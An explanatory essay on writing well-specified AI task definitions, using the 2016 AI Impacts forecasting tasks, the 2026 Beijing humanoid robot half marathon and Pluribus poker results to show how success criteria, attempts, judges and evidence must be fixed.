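# Well-specified AI tasks: how to define success, and how one task list can hide several definitions of it

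## What a task specification has to settle

A task specification is the text, and any accompanying program, that defines what an AI system must do and what counts as having done it. Researchers use specifications to ask experts when machines will be able to do a task, to compare models, and to run competitions. Many are a single sentence, such as "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker". Another example is to beat "the fastest human runners" over 5 km "through city streets using a bipedal robot body". Both come from *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), a list of 32 tasks from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop.

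Even tasks that sound as definite as these can have more than one reasonable interpretation, or reading. Suppose a poker program wins one of the smaller World Series events and then loses money in its next fifty tournaments. One careful reader will say the program has done the task because it won a World Series event. Another will say that one lucky week does not amount to playing "well enough". They agree about what happened in every hand but disagree about what the task's wording requires. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives an example from outside AI research. The answer to "Will Waymo expand to London?" could depend on a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and those events may happen months apart.

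### Where the two tasks came from

In *Concrete AI tasks bleg* (30 March 2016), Katja Grace asked readers of the AI Impacts blog to suggest tasks for a survey of AI researchers. She wanted tasks that AI could not yet do but might manage before it surpassed people at everything, and she gave 13 drafts and five aims. The tasks should come from many subfields of AI and cover a wide range of likely dates. They should be close to fairly narrow existing projects, so that experts could easily think about them. A 5 km race on two legs qualified, but an interpretive dance-off mixed too many skills. The tasks should also bear on specific hard technical problems and on large changes in the world, such as the replacement of all drivers. None of the five aims concerns how to tell whether a machine has done the task. Grace was collecting questions for forecasters, who can estimate when a task will be done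 without working out how to judge success.

The survey followed within weeks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that the team developed the questions through interviews with machine learning researchers and collected answers from 3 May to 28 June 2016. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, and estimated when they would be feasible, meaning roughly that a top laboratory could do them within a year if it chose to. The median estimate was 11.8 years for the race, from 28 people, and 3.6 years for poker, from 37. The welcome page in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* estimated that the entire questionnaire would take 12 minutes, which is too little time to read a page of rules for each task. The survey series is still running, and Portfolio's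 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that its fourth round came out in September 2026. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* tried to score the original forecasts, which required deciding what each sentence meant.

AI Impacts called the entries only "relatively well specified", and Grace (2017) called them "relatively well defined". Comparing the March drafts with the final list shows that "relatively" was a fair qualifier.

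The March draft described a race over rough terrain against "the best human 5k runner" and didn't mention legs. Grace clearly had legs in mind, because her note beside the draft called the event a bipedal race, but someone who read only the task line could have entered an off-road vehicle. The final wording fixes this by requiring a bipedal robot body. Moving the race to city streets also helps with the human comparison, because the fastest person over 5 km on a smooth surface may not be the fastest over rocks. But the final wording replaces the single best runner with "the fastest human runners", and it is unclear whether the robot must beat all of them or only one, and whether they have to be present. It is also still unclear whether a person may steer the robot or change its battery during the race.

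The draft version of the mathematics task was to build a system capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, "ignoring entry requirements", which it then explained as solving the problems better than the best high school students can. Those are two different levels, since many students win gold each year and a system could match the weakest of them without outdoing the strongest. The final entry has one level, which is to be as good as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students. That is an improvement, but it still leaves open which year's entrants count, whether "the best" means the top scorer or a group near the top, how long the system may take, and who marks its proofs.

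An edit to the StarCraft entry added detail but also created a new ambiguity. In March, the system had to beat the best players "with a human-like limit on moves per second". The final entry specifies a success rate (at least half the games) and an input (a video of the screen) but drops the speed limit, so it is unclear whether a program that wins by clicking faster than any human could would pass. In the table of tasks that Grace and colleagues printed in 2017, the sentence breaks off after "at least 50", apparently because of a typesetting error, and both the percentage and the video condition are missing.

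Some readers who responded to Grace (2016) specified tasks more exactly than the final list does. One proposed sorting unfamiliar objects with a success rate of at least 99%, with a lower rate as an easier variant. Another proposed writing a novel that tops a bestseller list, provided the system wrote it anonymously. The final list includes a bestseller task without that condition, so it is unclear whether a book would count if it sold because people were curious about its AI author.

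### Seven fields

The gaps in these entries fall under seven headings. A specification has to fill them all, either directly or by citing a rule book that does. The table shows how the poker and race entries compare under each heading.

| Field | What the author must decide | Poker entry | Race entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | What counts as the machine, and what people may do for it | Blank | A bipedal robot body; steering and repairs open |
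| Conditions and permitted resources | Setting, rules, equipment, training, time | The tournament's rules, so far as they can apply to a machine | City streets; course, weather and power supply open |
| Opponent or human comparison | Whose performance the system must match or beat, and how they performed | Whoever enters | "The fastest human runners", unnamed |
| Measure | The quantity that counts | Winning, or the skill that winning would show | Finishing order or time |
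| Threshold | The level at which the task is done | First place, in an unnamed event | Ahead of one runner, or of all |
| Number of attempts | How many tries, and how many must succeed | Blank | Blank |
| Judge and evidence | Who decides, and from what record | Blank | Blank |

The system is harder to define than it was in 2016. A language model that acts over many steps does so inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's engineering post *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests such an agent is testing the model and the harness together. Writing "an AI" in a specification therefore leaves open whether a success belongs to the model or to the model plus a program built for that one task.

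A limit on resources can be what makes a task hard. One entry on the 2016 list asks a system to defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. AI Impacts estimated that DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. The median respondent expected the task to take 17.6 years, though without the limit on training it would have been nearly achieved before the survey began.

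People tend to blur the human comparison, the measure and the threshold in ordinary speech, so it helps to distinguish them. Folding laundry "as well and as fast" as the median clothing store employee has an unusually clear human comparison, but it has two measures, quality and speed, and only speed has an obvious unit. The wording doesn't make clear how to judge a robot that folds more neatly than the employee but at half the speed.

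The number of attempts is the easiest detail to forget, and it can change whether a system counts as successful. If a system succeeds on each try with probability *p*, independently of its other tries, then in *k* tries it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and every time with probability *p*^*k*. Anthropic gives the example of *p* = 0.75 and three tries, where the chance of succeeding every time is about 42%. The chance of succeeding at least once is about 98%. That system would satisfy someone who wants a single working answer, but not someone who has to rely on it daily. On the 2016 list, only the StarCraft entry has a required success rate over repeated games. The theorem-proving entry uses the word "routinely" instead.

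A task specification also has to settle who judges the result. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. As the date approached, according to Juan Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, they could not tell what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" covered. One candidate, for example, was a test kitchen that at first gave its food away. They brought in an arbiter, who reached a decision but was still not certain of it. Naming the arbiter in 2016 would have saved them little more than the search for one. Gil argues that in such cases, people who forecast the question end up forecasting what the arbiter will decide.

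### What "well specified" means

A task is well specified when competent readers, given the same evidence, agree on whether a system has done it. Anthropic uses nearly the same standard for its own tests, where two experts working independently should agree on pass or fail. The evidence has to be the same because people also disagree over facts, which no wording can prevent. If two readers disagree because only one has seen a film of the race, the specification is not at fault.

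Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has a stricter-sounding test, described in *‘Operationalizable’ questions*: a genuine clairvoyant should be able to give the question a definite answer. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does badly, because even a complete view of the future would not reveal what sets one kind of goal apart from another. The test is good at exposing vague words, but it is too lenient about evidence, since a clairvoyant doesn't need records or measurements. A race task could pass it and still end in a dispute because nobody recorded whether a technician touched the robot at the third kilometre, which is why evidence should be a separate field.

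Agreement on what counts as success comes in degrees. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Herbert Simon (1973) listed as the first characteristic of a well structured problem a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical process for applying it. He also denied that any sharp boundary separates well structured problems from ill structured ones. In his view, problems start out ill structured and become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver. Some concepts resist this preparation because nobody has fixed their boundaries for every case. *Concepts, Structures, and Goals*, by Lynch, Ashley and colleagues, which is about AI in education, calls these concepts open-textured. Examples are "restaurant" and "the fastest human runners". A task's author cannot settle every borderline case, and needs to settle only those that a plausible attempt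 will run into.

How well a task is specified is separate from how hard it is. The Putnam task is among the clearer entries on the 2016 list, and Grace and colleagues report a median forecast of 33.8 years for it, one of the longest. A much vaguer entry, which requires a machine to explain its moves in a game in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman", had a median forecast of 10.2 years. Some of the March edits changed a task's difficulty without making it clearer. One moved the speech to be transcribed from a quiet room to a noisy one, and another cut the number of example images of a new object from ten to one. Importance is also separate from clarity. Gil distinguishes "uncompelling" questions, which are clear but which nobody cares to answer, from ambiguous ones.

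A precisely specified task can still be a poor measure of the ability, or construct, it is meant to test. Simon gives the example of a chess program, which cannot compute the best move and so maximises an approximate score for the position. One could define an approximate game in which "winning" means getting the highest such score. Everyone would agree on who had won, but a program could excel at this game and still lose at chess.

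A precise rule can force a verdict that everybody regrets. Gil describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, which accepted only the US Department of Defense as a source. The missile was launched, but the department declined to confirm the details, and the contract settled as "no". That question was well specified by the definition used here. Gil suggests that where a question's literal wording seems likely to conflict with its intent, some looseness and a trusted arbiter may work better than a tight rule. That is reasonable for an author who can find such an arbiter, but it makes the verdict harder to predict, which is a serious drawback for a task meant to stand for ten years and be read by people who have never met.

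### Milestones, benchmark items and contests

People put tasks to three main uses, and each has its habitual blanks.

A milestone is a task stated in advance so that people can forecast when AI will manage it. Its author usually specifies the level of performance carefully but leaves out the attempts, the judge and the evidence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI for which the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. This threshold rests on a preference that no company may ever have to act on or disclose, and they name no judge. They had been tying the milestone to the length of coding task that models can complete, but they concede that it is unclear what length corresponds to it, or whether any finite length does. The "Superhuman AI Researcher"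 milestone of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, rests on a similar hypothetical choice about research staff. Specialists leave similar gaps in conversation. A researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) offered as "a very concrete milestone" an AI that proposes a new idea for the next post-training paradigm (post-training is the work done on a model after its main training run) and verifies that it works at a scale of 30 billion. This leaves open how new the idea must be, how well it must work and who checks.

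A benchmark item is one test in a set that many models take. The judge comes first here, and it is generally a grader, meaning a program, a person or another model that marks each attempt. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, passes a solution if the failing tests now succeed and the others still do. That rule settles the measure, the threshold and the judge. The human comparison is often left blank, because the pass rule does not depend on how any person performed. Part of the conditions is sometimes missing too, because the text the model reads can omit something the grader checks. Anthropic mentions tasks that asked for a script without giving the file path where the tests would look for it. When the grader is a model, even the judge can be only partly specified. Microsoft (2026) warns developers that a criterion such as "uses the SDK correctly" (an SDK is a kit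 of code for building on a product) lets the judging model fill in its own partial understanding of "correctly". Even a fully specified item may make systems look more capable than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that software benchmark tasks lack features of real work such as incomplete information and limited resources, and may therefore overstate progress.

A public contest comes with a rule book, officials and a date, so the conditions, attempts and judge are mostly settled. The system and the human comparison are less well specified. Organisers who write rules for people have little reason to cover how many copies of an entrant may play, or who may repair an entrant halfway through. The machine also competes only against the people who enter, who may not be the best. AI Impacts tied its Angry Birds task, playing new levels "better than the best human players",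 to an existing AI competition, and Grace noted in September 2017 that the yearly Man vs. Machine Challenge had just taken place, with results still to come. A win there would have shown that a program beat that year's human entrants, but the rules gave no way to tell whether those entrants were the best human players.

Several entries on the 2016 list are milestones based on contests. The poker and Putnam tasks each name an event, which brings in a large body of rules and whatever those rules assume about the entrants. The race entry names no event, so its eighteen words have to specify everything that a rule book would otherwise cover.

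## Fixing the conditions: a robot in a foot race

On 19 April 2026, more than a hundred teams entered humanoid robots in a half marathon through Beijing, which came close to testing the race task on the 2016 list. The fastest robots beat the human world record by a wide margin. But the distance was 21.0975 km instead of the 5 km in the task, people steered most of the robots, and the champion needed help to get off the ground near the end. Whether AI has done the task depends on which of those facts matter.

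### The Beijing half marathons

Beijing E-Town, an economic development zone, held its first robot half marathon in April 2025. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025), 20 teams took part and the robot Tiangong Ultra won in about 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Only six robots finished, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). At the winner's pace, 5 km takes 38 minutes, which many casual joggers could match.

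The rules of that first race defined an entrant loosely. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town*, robots had to have a humanoid appearance and two legs, and could not use wheels. But teams could change batteries, and could replace the robot with a ten-minute penalty each time. A team could therefore complete the course as a relay, and its time would then not be that of any single robot.

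For 2026 the organisers wanted the robots to rely less on people. Yang (2025), in *Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon*, reported heavier penalties for battery changes and robot replacements. The Beijing Municipal Government (2025) announced that remote operators would have to stay in their vehicles unless absolutely necessary. The journalist 孙, in *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*, gave the planned scoring rule:

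- autonomous robot: result = net time + penalties
- remote-controlled robot: result = 1.2 × net time + penalties

The Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) confirms the coefficient of 1.2 and describes how officials ran the race. They released one robot every 30 seconds and timed the race with chips and pressure-sensitive mats. A judge in a golf cart accompanied each robot and recorded rule violations, battery changes and penalty times. Macao News reported that robots and people followed the same route in separate lanes.

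The robot with the fastest raw time, 48:19, ran under remote control. The champion, which steered itself, finished in 50:26. Honor, a Chinese phone maker, built both. The human record was 57:20, set by Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda in Lisbon the month before. The remote-controlled robot's raw time beat that record by nine minutes, but its weighted time (48:19 multiplied by 1.2) was 57:59, 39 seconds slower than the record.

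Any coefficient above about 1.04 would have put the autonomous robot first, but the comparison with Kiplimo depended heavily on the exact value. The remote-controlled robot's weighted time would have been faster than his record with a coefficient of 1.18 and slower with 1.19. Another Beijing event, the World Humanoid Robot Games, used a different convention in its first year. Its rulebook, 世界人形机器人运动会组委会's *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (2025), multiplied autonomous times by 0.8 and left remote-controlled times unchanged. That favours autonomy slightly more than the half marathon's rule does, yet it would leave the remote-controlled run at 48:19, well ahead of the record.

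A weighted time is useful for ranking robots against each other when the organisers want to reward autonomy, but it doesn't measure how fast they ran. A comparison with people should use the raw time, with autonomy specified as a separate condition that a robot either meets or doesn't. Penalties also need to be separated from running time. The champion's 50:26 may include penalties, but the scoring rule only adds time, so the robot's running time was at most 50:26.

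A judge working from press reports would also have to check which robot each name refers to. The official announcement calls the champion Shandian, the Chinese word for lightning. Smithsonian magazine calls it Lightning, and Macao News calls it Flash. *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon* (Jones, 2026) uses the name Lightning for the remote-controlled robot that lost the title.

### From 21 km to 5 km

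The winning robot's average pace works out at 11:57 for 5 km (50:26 × 5 ÷ 21.0975). The 5 km road record is a fairer comparison than Kiplimo's half-marathon average, which converts to 13:35, because people run faster over shorter distances. Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia set a men's record of 12:49 in Barcelona on 31 December 2021. The robot's average was 52 seconds faster, so it would still be ahead if someone later improved the record by the usual few seconds.

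The course contains four consecutive 5 km stretches, and the robot covered all four in less than 50:26. However it paced itself, it must have covered at least one of them in under 12:37, about 12 seconds faster than Aregawi's record, although it may have entered that stretch at full speed or run part of it downhill.

So the robot was almost certainly fast enough, but it didn't start at a line, run 5 km and stop. Going the longer distance was probably harder, since a robot has to keep its motors cool and its battery charged for 50 minutes instead of 12. Someone who reads the entry as a question about ability will accept the longer run, but someone who reads it as a description of an event won't, because nobody held the event. The organisers could at least publish an official 5 km split from the next race, on 18 April 2027, if they put one of their timing mats at that mark (Beijing Municipal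 Government, *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration*, 2026).

### What the pace leaves open

"Beat" and "race" suggest competitors who start together and try to finish first. The December plan had people and robots starting simultaneously, but the robots were released one every 30 seconds, so at most one can have left with the human field. At that rate, a hundred robots would take 49 and a half minutes to start, and if the champion had gone first, it would have been within a minute of the finish when the last one left. Crossing the line first means little when starts are this far apart. The remote-controlled robot was 2 minutes and 7 seconds faster than the champion, but the champion would still have finished ahead of it by starting five places, or 2 and a half minutes, earlier.

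The separate lanes matter less. The barrier keeps a 25 km/h machine from hitting anyone, and humans and robots still cover the same route, though it also removes the difficulty of getting past other runners. The human field was also slower than the world's best. Zhao Haijie won the men's race in 1:07:47, more than ten minutes behind Kiplimo's record, so a robot could have beaten everyone there without coming close to the best human time.

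The course itself fits the 2016 wording fairly well. 李 (2026) describes real municipal roads with slopes, sharp bends, manhole covers and changes between hard and soft surfaces. The last part ran through a park, but few people would reject the course for that.

About 40% of the robots steered themselves, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The 2016 entry doesn't specify whether the robot must steer itself. Remote control is arguably acceptable, because an operator who tells the robot to bear left isn't placing its feet or keeping it upright, and balance at speed is a large part of what makes two-legged running difficult. But the entry is on a list of AI tasks, and most readers would assume that the AI does the whole task. The winning robot was autonomous, so this disagreement doesn't affect the verdict on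 speed.

"Autonomous" needs a definition too. The organisers offered to help each team map the course, and barriers and closed roads kept traffic and other runners out of the way.

A robot that follows a stored map along a fenced lane has a much easier problem than one that must find its way through a street it has never seen. Human racers also know the route in advance, so allowing a map seems fair, but the specification should include that condition.

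Human help is the most serious obstacle to a clear verdict. Smithsonian magazine, citing the New York Times, reported that the champion crashed into a barricade and fell in the last stretch, and that people helped it back up. The rules allowed some help. 李 reports that humans could intervene with autonomous robots in four kinds of situation, but doesn't list them. Under the Games rulebook, an operator must ask the referee for permission before entering the track to set a fallen robot upright, and the clock keeps running. A 30-second penalty applies only if the operator gets in another robot's way.

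A time penalty cannot turn an assisted run into an unassisted one. The champion was almost seven minutes faster than Kiplimo, so a penalty for the fall would barely reduce its lead, but a robot that cannot stand up by itself would not finish without help. The two runners-up, both autonomous Honor robots, may be better evidence. They finished in about 51 and 53 minutes, or roughly 12:05 and 12:34 per 5 km, and both paces are faster than Aregawi's record. If either robot ran without help, a reader who accepts pace as the measure can disregard the champion's fall.

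Repairs raise a similar problem. Macao News describes one robot that fell near the start and carried on with packing tape holding its upper body together. Battery changes are easier to deal with. A robot that may change batteries can carry a lighter one, which is a real advantage in a 21 km race, but a ban would make little difference over 5 km. The Games rulebook forbids battery changes in a 1,500 m race with a time limit of 40 minutes, and a record-breaking 5 km run would take less than a third of that.

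The word "bipedal" puts almost no limit on a robot's body. A machine three metres tall with legs like stilts would qualify. Honor's robot has legs about 95 cm long and, according to Smithsonian magazine, is five and a half feet (about 168 cm) tall, so its legs make up about 57% of its height. The running website iRunFar (2026) noted that the robot had essentially no head or hands, which saves weight. The Games rulebook limits proportions instead of size. With the legs fully extended, the distance from the centre of gravity to the soles must be between 40% and 70% of the robot's height. The rulebook also bans springs and other take-off aids in the jumping events, but has no similar ban for runners.

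These details affect what a win would show about AI. Alan Fern, an Oregon State University roboticist quoted in Smithsonian magazine, thinks the result reflects Chinese hardware manufacturing more than a scientific advance. Long legs and liquid cooling certainly help, and a limit on the robot's body would reduce that advantage. But it wouldn't show how much of a win came from the software and how much from the motors, and probably no running task could.

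### Shorter races in August 2026

The second World Humanoid Robot Games took place in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026, in an indoor speed skating arena. Some reports of the winning 100 m time give 8.86 seconds and others 8.64, because they describe different rounds. *A Beijing track robot crossed the 100 meter line in 8.86 seconds* (Rojas, 2026) reports the semifinal of the large-size division on 25 August, while Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* gives 8.64 for the final a day later. The same robot model, Tiangong Ultra, had run 9.39 in the opening round, so all three times beat Usain Bolt's 9.58. The Beijing Municipal Government (2026) had announced in April that the 100 m would be fully autonomous.

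A sprint time is weak evidence of how fast a robot can run 5 km, but a 1,500 m time is more useful. *Autonomous athletes* (相, 2026) reports a winning time of 2:21.64 for the 1,500 m, against a human record of 3:26. Robots have therefore run faster than the human record by about 45% over 1,500 m and 14% over the half marathon. Different robots ran these races on different surfaces four months apart, so the results are no substitute for a 5 km result, but it would be surprising if the human record held at 5 km.

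The published Games times may be weighted. Under the 2025 rulebook, an autonomous robot's final result was its elapsed time multiplied by 0.8. If the 2026 organisers kept that rule for the longer races and published weighted results, the 1,500 m winner actually took 2:57, which is still faster than the human record. The 400 m winner's time would rise from 38.15 seconds to 47.69, slower than the human record of 43.03. Specifying elapsed time as the measure avoids this problem.

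### Readings and verdicts

The table applies several reasonable readings of the 2016 entry to the evidence from Beijing.

| Reading | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A two-legged robot holds a pace faster than the 5 km road record | 11:57 per 5 km, against 12:49 | Done |
| The robot also steers itself | The champion was autonomous | Done |
| The robot also runs without physical help | People lifted the champion; the runners-up may have run unaided | Open |
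| A robot beats everyone in a human race on the same route | 50:26, against 1:07:47 | Done, over 21.1 km |
| A robot beats the record in a timed 5 km run | The Beijing race was a half marathon | Not shown |
| A robot and the world's fastest runners start together over 5 km | Staggered starts, and Kiplimo's record came from another race | Not shown |

The evidence shows at most that robots are fast enough. I would not mark the literal task as done, because nobody raced the distance it specifies.

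The wording below would let a judge give one answer.

| Field | Rewritten race task |
|---|---|
| System | One two-legged robot without wheels or springs, no more than 2 m tall, that meets the Games' 40–70% rule on body proportions. It receives no instructions from people after the start command. It may use a stored map and satellite positioning. |
| Conditions and permitted resources | A 5 km course on paved city streets, closed to traffic and certified under the rules for human road records. The robot keeps the battery it starts with. Nobody touches or repairs it during the run, and if it falls it must get up by itself. Any breach makes the attempt a failure. |
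| Opponent or human comparison | The men's world record for 5 km on the road, as it stands on the day of the first attempt. No human runners need to take part. |
| Measure | Time from the starting signal until the robot's torso crosses the finish line, with no coefficient. |
| Threshold | At least one second faster than the record. |
| Number of attempts | Three, on different days, which the team announces in advance. The same robot makes all three, and two must succeed. The team may repair it between attempts. |
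| Judge and evidence | A road-race referee, a timekeeper and a robotics engineer, none with ties to the team, decide by majority. They need the course certificate, chip times for every kilometre, unbroken video of the robot and its operators, and a log of radio signals to the robot. An attempt with missing evidence fails. |

Some of these choices are close to arbitrary. A height limit of 1.9 m would work as well as 2 m, and an author who cares only about speed could drop the limits on the robot's body. Using a record instead of live opponents is less dramatic, but the organisers don't have to recruit the world's fastest runners.

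The rule on attempts makes the largest difference. Suppose a robot beats the record on 30% of its runs, and each run is independent. In three attempts, it has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 22% chance of succeeding at least twice. A robot that succeeds on 90% of its runs has a 97% chance of succeeding at least twice. Requiring two successes is stricter than the standard for people, who need only one run to set a record. It also guards against a company that builds many robots and counts only the best run. Honor had at least four fast robots in the Beijing race, and under a rule that accepts any single success, each would have counted as another attempt.

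## Defining a win when luck plays a part: poker

A robot that beats the human record for running 5 km is fast, because nobody runs that time by luck. But a program can win a poker tournament by luck, so it may be no better than the people it beat. If playing "well enough to win the World Series of Poker" means having the skill to win rather than winning the title, the task's author also has to decide how much play counts as evidence of that skill.

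### What "win the World Series" could mean

The World Series of Poker is a summer-long series of tournaments in Las Vegas, with 100 events in 2026 according to Pokerati's *2026 WSOP Final Week Recap* (2026). In the best known, the Main Event, each entrant pays $10,000 to play no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player combines two private cards with five shared ones, and "no-limit" means that players may bet all their chips at any time. Most people probably mean the Main Event when they talk about winning the World Series, but the winners of the other 99 events also hold World Series titles.

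Those events differ enormously in size. In the last week of the 2026 series, fields ranged from 148 entries to 11,185. Halfway through the 2025 series, Card Player's *Trio Of Triumphs Makes It Eight WSOP Bracelets For Benny Glaser* (2025) reported fields of 63 entries, at $250,000 each, to 19,654.

They also cover different games. Some use pot-limit Omaha, in which players hold four private cards and the size of the pot caps each bet. Others rotate through several variants. Omaha has the same sequence of betting rounds as hold'em, and seven-card stud usually has fixed bet sizes, which make a game easier for computers. A laboratory that can build a strong hold'em program could therefore probably build strong programs for the other games, but separate programs wouldn't satisfy a task that requires a single program to play them all.

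The number of players changes what success in poker can mean. Brown and Sandholm explain this in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A task author could therefore define success in two-player poker as coming close to that strategy, without naming an opponent.

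With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds. Brown and Sandholm describe a game in which everyone picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player chooses a different one, they end up unevenly spaced. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm instead set the practical goal of consistently beating people, including elite professionals. A task for a full table therefore has to specify which people the AI must beat.

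Tournament play also differs from cash play. In a cash game, chips are money and a player who runs out can buy more. In most tournaments, a player who runs out is eliminated, and the order of elimination determines the prizes. Tournament players also have to cope with stacks of very different sizes. The nine finalists of the 2026 Main Event sat down with stacks ranging from 15 to 129 times the big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) follows a common research convention and resets both players to 200 big blinds before every hand, so a good result on it doesn't show that a program can play a short stack.

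If the game is played in person, the author must decide whether the machine has to see its own cards and push its own chips, or whether a person may do it. Human opponents also watch each other. Greg Mueller, who finished third in 2026, told Card Player (2026) that he relies on "live reads" more than on the mathematical study that younger players do. Online play removes the need for a robot, but it also prevents players from seeing each other's faces.

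The phrase "well enough to win" is the hardest part to interpret. It seems to describe an ability, as in saying that a student writes well enough to win a prize, whether or not the student enters. But everyone in the Main Event has some chance of winning, so taken literally, the phrase covers almost any legal player. If it refers to skill, it needs a threshold, which the entry doesn't give.

### What a single title would show

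The 2026 Main Event had 9,208 entries, according to PokerNews' *Lucas Jumalon Goes Wire-to-Wire at Final Table for 2026 WSOP Main Event* (2026). A program ten times as likely to win as the average entrant would have a chance of *p* = 10/9,208, or about 0.109%. It would need about 638 entries, from ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), to have an even chance of winning at least one title. The Main Event is held once a year, so this would take more than six centuries.

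The same program would be much more likely to win a title if any event counted. Pokerati lists the field sizes of 13 events from the final week. A player who managed to enter them all, and was ten times as likely as the average entrant to win each one, would have had about a 19% chance of winning at least one title, compared with about 2% for an average player. A laboratory could also enter many copies of its program. A hundred copies in the Main Event would together have roughly a 10% chance of winning it, ignoring their effect on each other. A specification that requires a title therefore has to limit both the events that count and the number of entries.

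Ten times the average is a generous assumption. In *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, Levitt and Miles (2011) used information from before the 2010 World Series to classify some players as highly skilled. These players made an average return of over 30% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost 15%. Skill clearly matters, but the skilled players got back only about 1.5 times as much per dollar as the others. If they were also 1.5 times as likely to finish first, each would need to play about 4,200 Main Events for an even chance of winning a title. Their real advantage in first places may be greater, because average returns also include many small prizes.

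Prize money, like titles, depends heavily on luck. In 2026 the nine finalists' prizes ranged from $1 million to $10 million, and those prizes alone give the return on a single entry a standard deviation of about 13.6 entry fees. A judge would need results from about 16,000 Main Events to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true 30% profit from luck.

The result of the 2026 tournament depended heavily on a few cards. On the eighth day, Lucas Jumalon, the eventual champion, was all in with ace-ten against ace-queen and had about a one-in-four chance of winning the hand. According to Infobae's *La fortuna que se llevó un jugador de póker de 22 años* (2026), he won the last hand with king-six against ace-seven, the stronger starting hand. Michael Gagliano, whose name is also on the list of professionals who played the program Pluribus in 2019, finished fourth. He told Card Player that this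 was about his 17th Main Event, and that before 2025 he had won money in only one. His results in those earlier tournaments would have made him look like a poor player.

### Pluribus against professionals

Researchers get around this problem by counting chips over thousands of hands. The best-known multiplayer test is Brown and Sandholm's test of Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. Pluribus started by playing at random and learned by playing against copies of itself, without using any human games. After each practice hand, it calculated how much better or worse its other options would have turned out, and then chose the better ones more often. Eight days on one 64-core server, which would cost about $144 to rent in the cloud, produced a rough strategy for the whole game.

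During a match, Pluribus generally used the rough strategy only in the first of the four betting rounds. After that, it searched for a better strategy for the hand in progress, allowing for each player to continue in any of four styles. Before acting, it worked out what it would do with every hand it might be holding, so that its bets wouldn't reveal its cards.

In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. The professionals used fixed aliases, so they could study each other's habits without knowing each other's identities. They divided $50,000 according to their results. In a second experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus.

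The standard unit for such results is a thousandth of a big blind per hand. Pluribus won an average of 48 in the main experiment, with a standard error of 25, and 32 in the second, with a standard error of 15. The first figure equals 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual win rate at around 5, which presumably includes games against weaker opponents than Pluribus faced.

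These results don't translate directly into a chance of winning the World Series. Pluribus played a fixed strategy and did not adapt to its opponents' habits. That works well against professionals, who have few bad habits. But the Main Event also attracts amateurs, and its 2026 finalists included an optician from Cyprus. A human expert who notices that someone plays almost every hand can change tactics and win more from that person than Pluribus would.

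### Taking luck out with AIVAT

The figures for Pluribus are its chip winnings after Brown and Sandholm adjusted them with AIVAT, a method that estimates how lucky a player was and subtracts the luck.

Suppose two players have each put 100 chips into a pot, and one of them has an 80% chance of winning it when the last card comes. On average, that player gains 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 chips. If the player wins, the gain is 100 chips, 40 of which are good luck. If the player loses, the result is −100, which includes 160 chips of bad luck. Removing the luck leaves a gain of 60 chips in either case.

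AIVAT makes this kind of adjustment throughout a hand. Each time a card is dealt, it compares the estimated value of the new position with the average value over all the cards that could have been dealt. It does the same for the actions of any player whose strategy the judge knows, because good poker programs choose some actions at random. It also averages the result over the private cards that this player could have held. The corrections for luck average out to zero whatever value estimates the judge uses, so they favour no player, though poor estimates leave more luck in the result.

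Provost and colleagues published each part of the calculation for a set of language models, which played 5,000 two-player hands each against a program called GTO Wizard AI. GPT-5.4's figures, in big blinds per 100 hands, were:

- chips actually won: +29.05
- result averaged over the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held: +5.52
- luck with the cards: +9.59
- luck with the opponent's actions: +13.77
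- corrected result: 5.52 − 9.59 − 13.77 = −17.84

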